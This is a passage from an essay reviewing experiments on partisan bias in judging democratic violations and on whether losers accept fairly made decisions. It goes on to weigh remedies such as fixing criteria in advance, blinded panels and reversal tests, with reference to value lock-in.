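Graham and Svolik's respondents mostly knew that the practices they excused were undemocratic. The vast majority had correctly rated them as such one to three weeks before choosing between candidates. Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, argues that people often avoid the conflict between democratic principles and their policy preferences by no longer seeing a violation as one when it serves a policy they like.

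About 3,300 Americans read short stories about an unnamed senator and said whether the senator's behaviour made the country more or less democratic. In one story, the senator hosts a dinner for a group that wants more immigration, and in another for a group that wants less. In the undemocratic versions, the senator also promises the group a veto over immigration laws in return for campaign donations.

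People at either end of the political spectrum rated ordinary behaviour about one point more democratic, on a five-point scale, when they agreed with the policy. The gap was about half a point when the behaviour was undemocratic. The table shows the share who called undemocratic behaviour highly undemocratic.

| | For a left-wing policy | For a right-wing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing respondents | 36% | 62% |
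| Right-wing respondents | 51% | 27% |

Respondents gave procedure some weight: on average, they rated the undemocratic versions lower. But those with clearly left-wing or right-wing views, about two-thirds of the sample, on average rated their own side's undemocratic behaviour as at least as democratic as the other side's ordinary behaviour. The two groups also disagreed more about large violations, such as proposals to ban union leaders or business leaders from running for Congress for ten years, than about smaller ones, such as false statements in an advertisement.

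Krishnarajan repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies. The pattern held in most of them but was weaker in long-established democracies that work well. The results from Israel were inconsistent.

One possible explanation is that the two sides apply different tests evenly, rather than one test unevenly. Someone who thinks democracy requires generous treatment of migrants could sincerely call a lawful plan to cut immigration undemocratic. Similarly, the judges who have used Ely's theory to support opposite positions on abortion may have done so because they disagree about who lacks a voice. Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen found some support for this explanation in an experiment in Poland, where people's ideas of what democracy means affected whether they recognised violations and punished them.

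Krishnarajan anticipated this objection. Before reading any stories, the American respondents chose the feature of democracy they thought most important, such as free and fair elections. When they later said how the senator's behaviour affected that feature, they still favoured their own side. A dinner for one campaign group seems unlikely to make elections less free than an identical dinner for its rival. Different ideas of democracy may explain part of the disagreement, but people also seem to apply their own idea unevenly.

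### Whether losers accept a fair decision

Older findings are more encouraging. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people will accept unwelcome decisions if they think the procedure was fair. In 1989, for example, Tom Tyler reported that Chicago residents' satisfaction with how legal authorities had treated them depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on the outcome.

Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, point out that thinking a procedure is fair is different from the procedure being fair. They ran 28 experiments in Sweden in which they varied the actual procedure. In the last experiment, a representative sample of 1,001 adults first said whether they wanted their municipality to ban begging. They then imagined that the municipality had made a decision, and read that it was made either by citizens in a referendum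 or by the local council. All the scales in the table run from 0 to 1.

| | Effect on how fair the procedure seemed | Effect on willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a referendum instead of a council vote | 0.123 | 0.024 |
| Getting the decision one wanted | 0.258 | 0.416 |

The 0.416 is about two and a half points on the seven-point scale that respondents used. The 0.024 is too small to distinguish from zero.

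These results explain why the earlier research looked so encouraging. People who thought the procedure was fair were much more willing to accept the decision, but winning increased perceived fairness twice as much as holding a referendum did. A researcher who measured only perceived fairness and acceptance would find a strong link between them and might attribute to the procedure an effect that came largely from the outcome.

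But a referendum and a council vote are both respectable ways to decide about begging, so people had little reason to reject either. Esaiasson and colleagues also tested a plainly unfair procedure. They gave school classes money, on average about $290, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. In some classes, the experimenters sided with the option that had lost the vote and made the pupils vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 higher in classes where they did not interfere, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.249, so the procedure mattered, though less than the outcome. A coup or a rigged vote might have a larger effect.

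In separate work on how politicians respond to the public, Esaiasson and colleagues found that listening to citizens and explaining a decision won more acceptance than following majority opinion. But this worked only if people believed politicians had paid attention to them, which those on the losing side found hard to believe. Hampshire's rule of hearing the other side is meant to protect the losing side, but it may therefore reassure them least.

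### Why uneven use does not refute the test

None of these experiments can show whether the process test is correct. Arithmetic would still be correct if shopkeepers made more mistakes in their own favour than in their customers'. People might also apply a bad test consistently. A registrar who turned away every voter without land, including friends and rich relatives, would be even-handed, but the rule would still favour landowners.

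The results don't favour the content test either. Anyone who judges a lock-in by its values has to rely on their own values from the start, so there is no reason to expect their verdicts to be more impartial. But the process test does lose part of its practical advantage, because two groups that agree on the test may still disagree about nearly every important case.

Lock-in would probably make people judge procedures even less evenly. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, about 16 per cent of respondents deserted the undemocratic candidate when the two candidates' policies were the same or their differences cancelled out. The share fell as the policies moved further apart and voters had more to lose. Far more would be at stake in a decision that fixed a society's values for a million years than in a seat in a state legislature. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments tested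 a decision like that, but it is hard to see why higher stakes would make people fairer.

*Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz and Adjodah, 2023) found that people turn against democratic rules partly because they believe their opponents will do so first. *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"* (Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke, 2025) repeated the experiment in Germany. Correcting participants' beliefs about their opponents' commitment to democracy lowered the participants' own willingness to subvert democratic norms from 0.25 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was slightly larger than in the original study.

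This is encouraging for MacAskill's argument that rival groups would have less reason to race if each could be sure that nobody would lock in their values. But the correction works only when the fear is exaggerated. If a rival really is preparing to seize control, accurate information will make people more afraid.

Civic education may also help. Eroglu, Finkel and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing Democracy over Party?*, tested online lessons in an experiment with more than 41,000 people. They concluded that civic education can make polarised voters more willing to choose a democratic candidate over an undemocratic one from their own party. Critics of civic education would ask which idea of democracy the lessons taught.

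### Fixing the criteria in advance

An obvious remedy is to have people say what counts as a fair procedure before they know who will benefit. The Fourteenth Amendment shows the risk of not doing this. Nobody had settled whether a state could withdraw its ratification, so Congress counted Ohio and New Jersey, which had both tried to withdraw, already knowing that this would help the amendment it wanted.

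Krishnarajan's results suggest that a general criterion such as "elections are free and fair" isn't enough, because respondents who had chosen their own standard beforehand still applied it unevenly. A rule that no official may exclude journalists from a press conference because of their newspaper's politics leaves much less room for interpretation. People who wanted to excuse a senator for breaking it would have to argue openly for an exception.

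Someone can follow precise rules exactly and still do something terrible. Article V sets precise criteria for proposing an amendment, and Congress met them when it approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have protected slavery. Precise rules for value lock-in would also have to cover technologies that nobody has built yet. If the rules left room for judgement in unforeseen cases, partisanship could return in the cases that mattered most.

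### Judges who do not know which side gains

Another remedy is to keep the judges from knowing whom a procedure helps, so that they cannot favour their own side. A panel might read that a politician had offered a campaign group a veto over legislation in return for donations, without learning what the group wanted. Two of the earlier results suggest this is promising. Graham and Svolik's respondents were good at recognising undemocratic practices before they had to choose between candidates, and Skitka found no link between moral conviction and perceived fairness when nothing threatened people's position.

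But some procedures are hard to disguise. Suppose a panel reads that a national legislature put ten regions under military rule until they gave the vote to a group they had excluded and approved a constitutional amendment. Americans who remember school history will recognise Reconstruction. Leaving out the excluded group would hide it better, but would also remove the best argument for what Congress did.

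The inclusion question creates the same difficulty in any case. Panel members who read only that a law denied the vote to "some people" can't tell whether those people were enslaved adults, small children or tourists. They need to know this to judge whether the law wronged them, and once they know, they will use their own views about who is entitled to a say.

In a reversal test, judges read the full story, with no relevant facts hidden, and then read it again with the two sides swapped. Krishnarajan did something similar, but gave the matching stories about left-wing and right-wing senators to different people. A judge who condemns only one version has to name a difference that justifies the two verdicts. This would catch someone who objects to gerrymandering only when the other party does it, but not the Kentucky legislator of 1861 who believed that only white men belonged to the people.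 He could swap Democrats for Republicans, or North for South, and give the same answer, because swapping the parties would not bring in those he had excluded.
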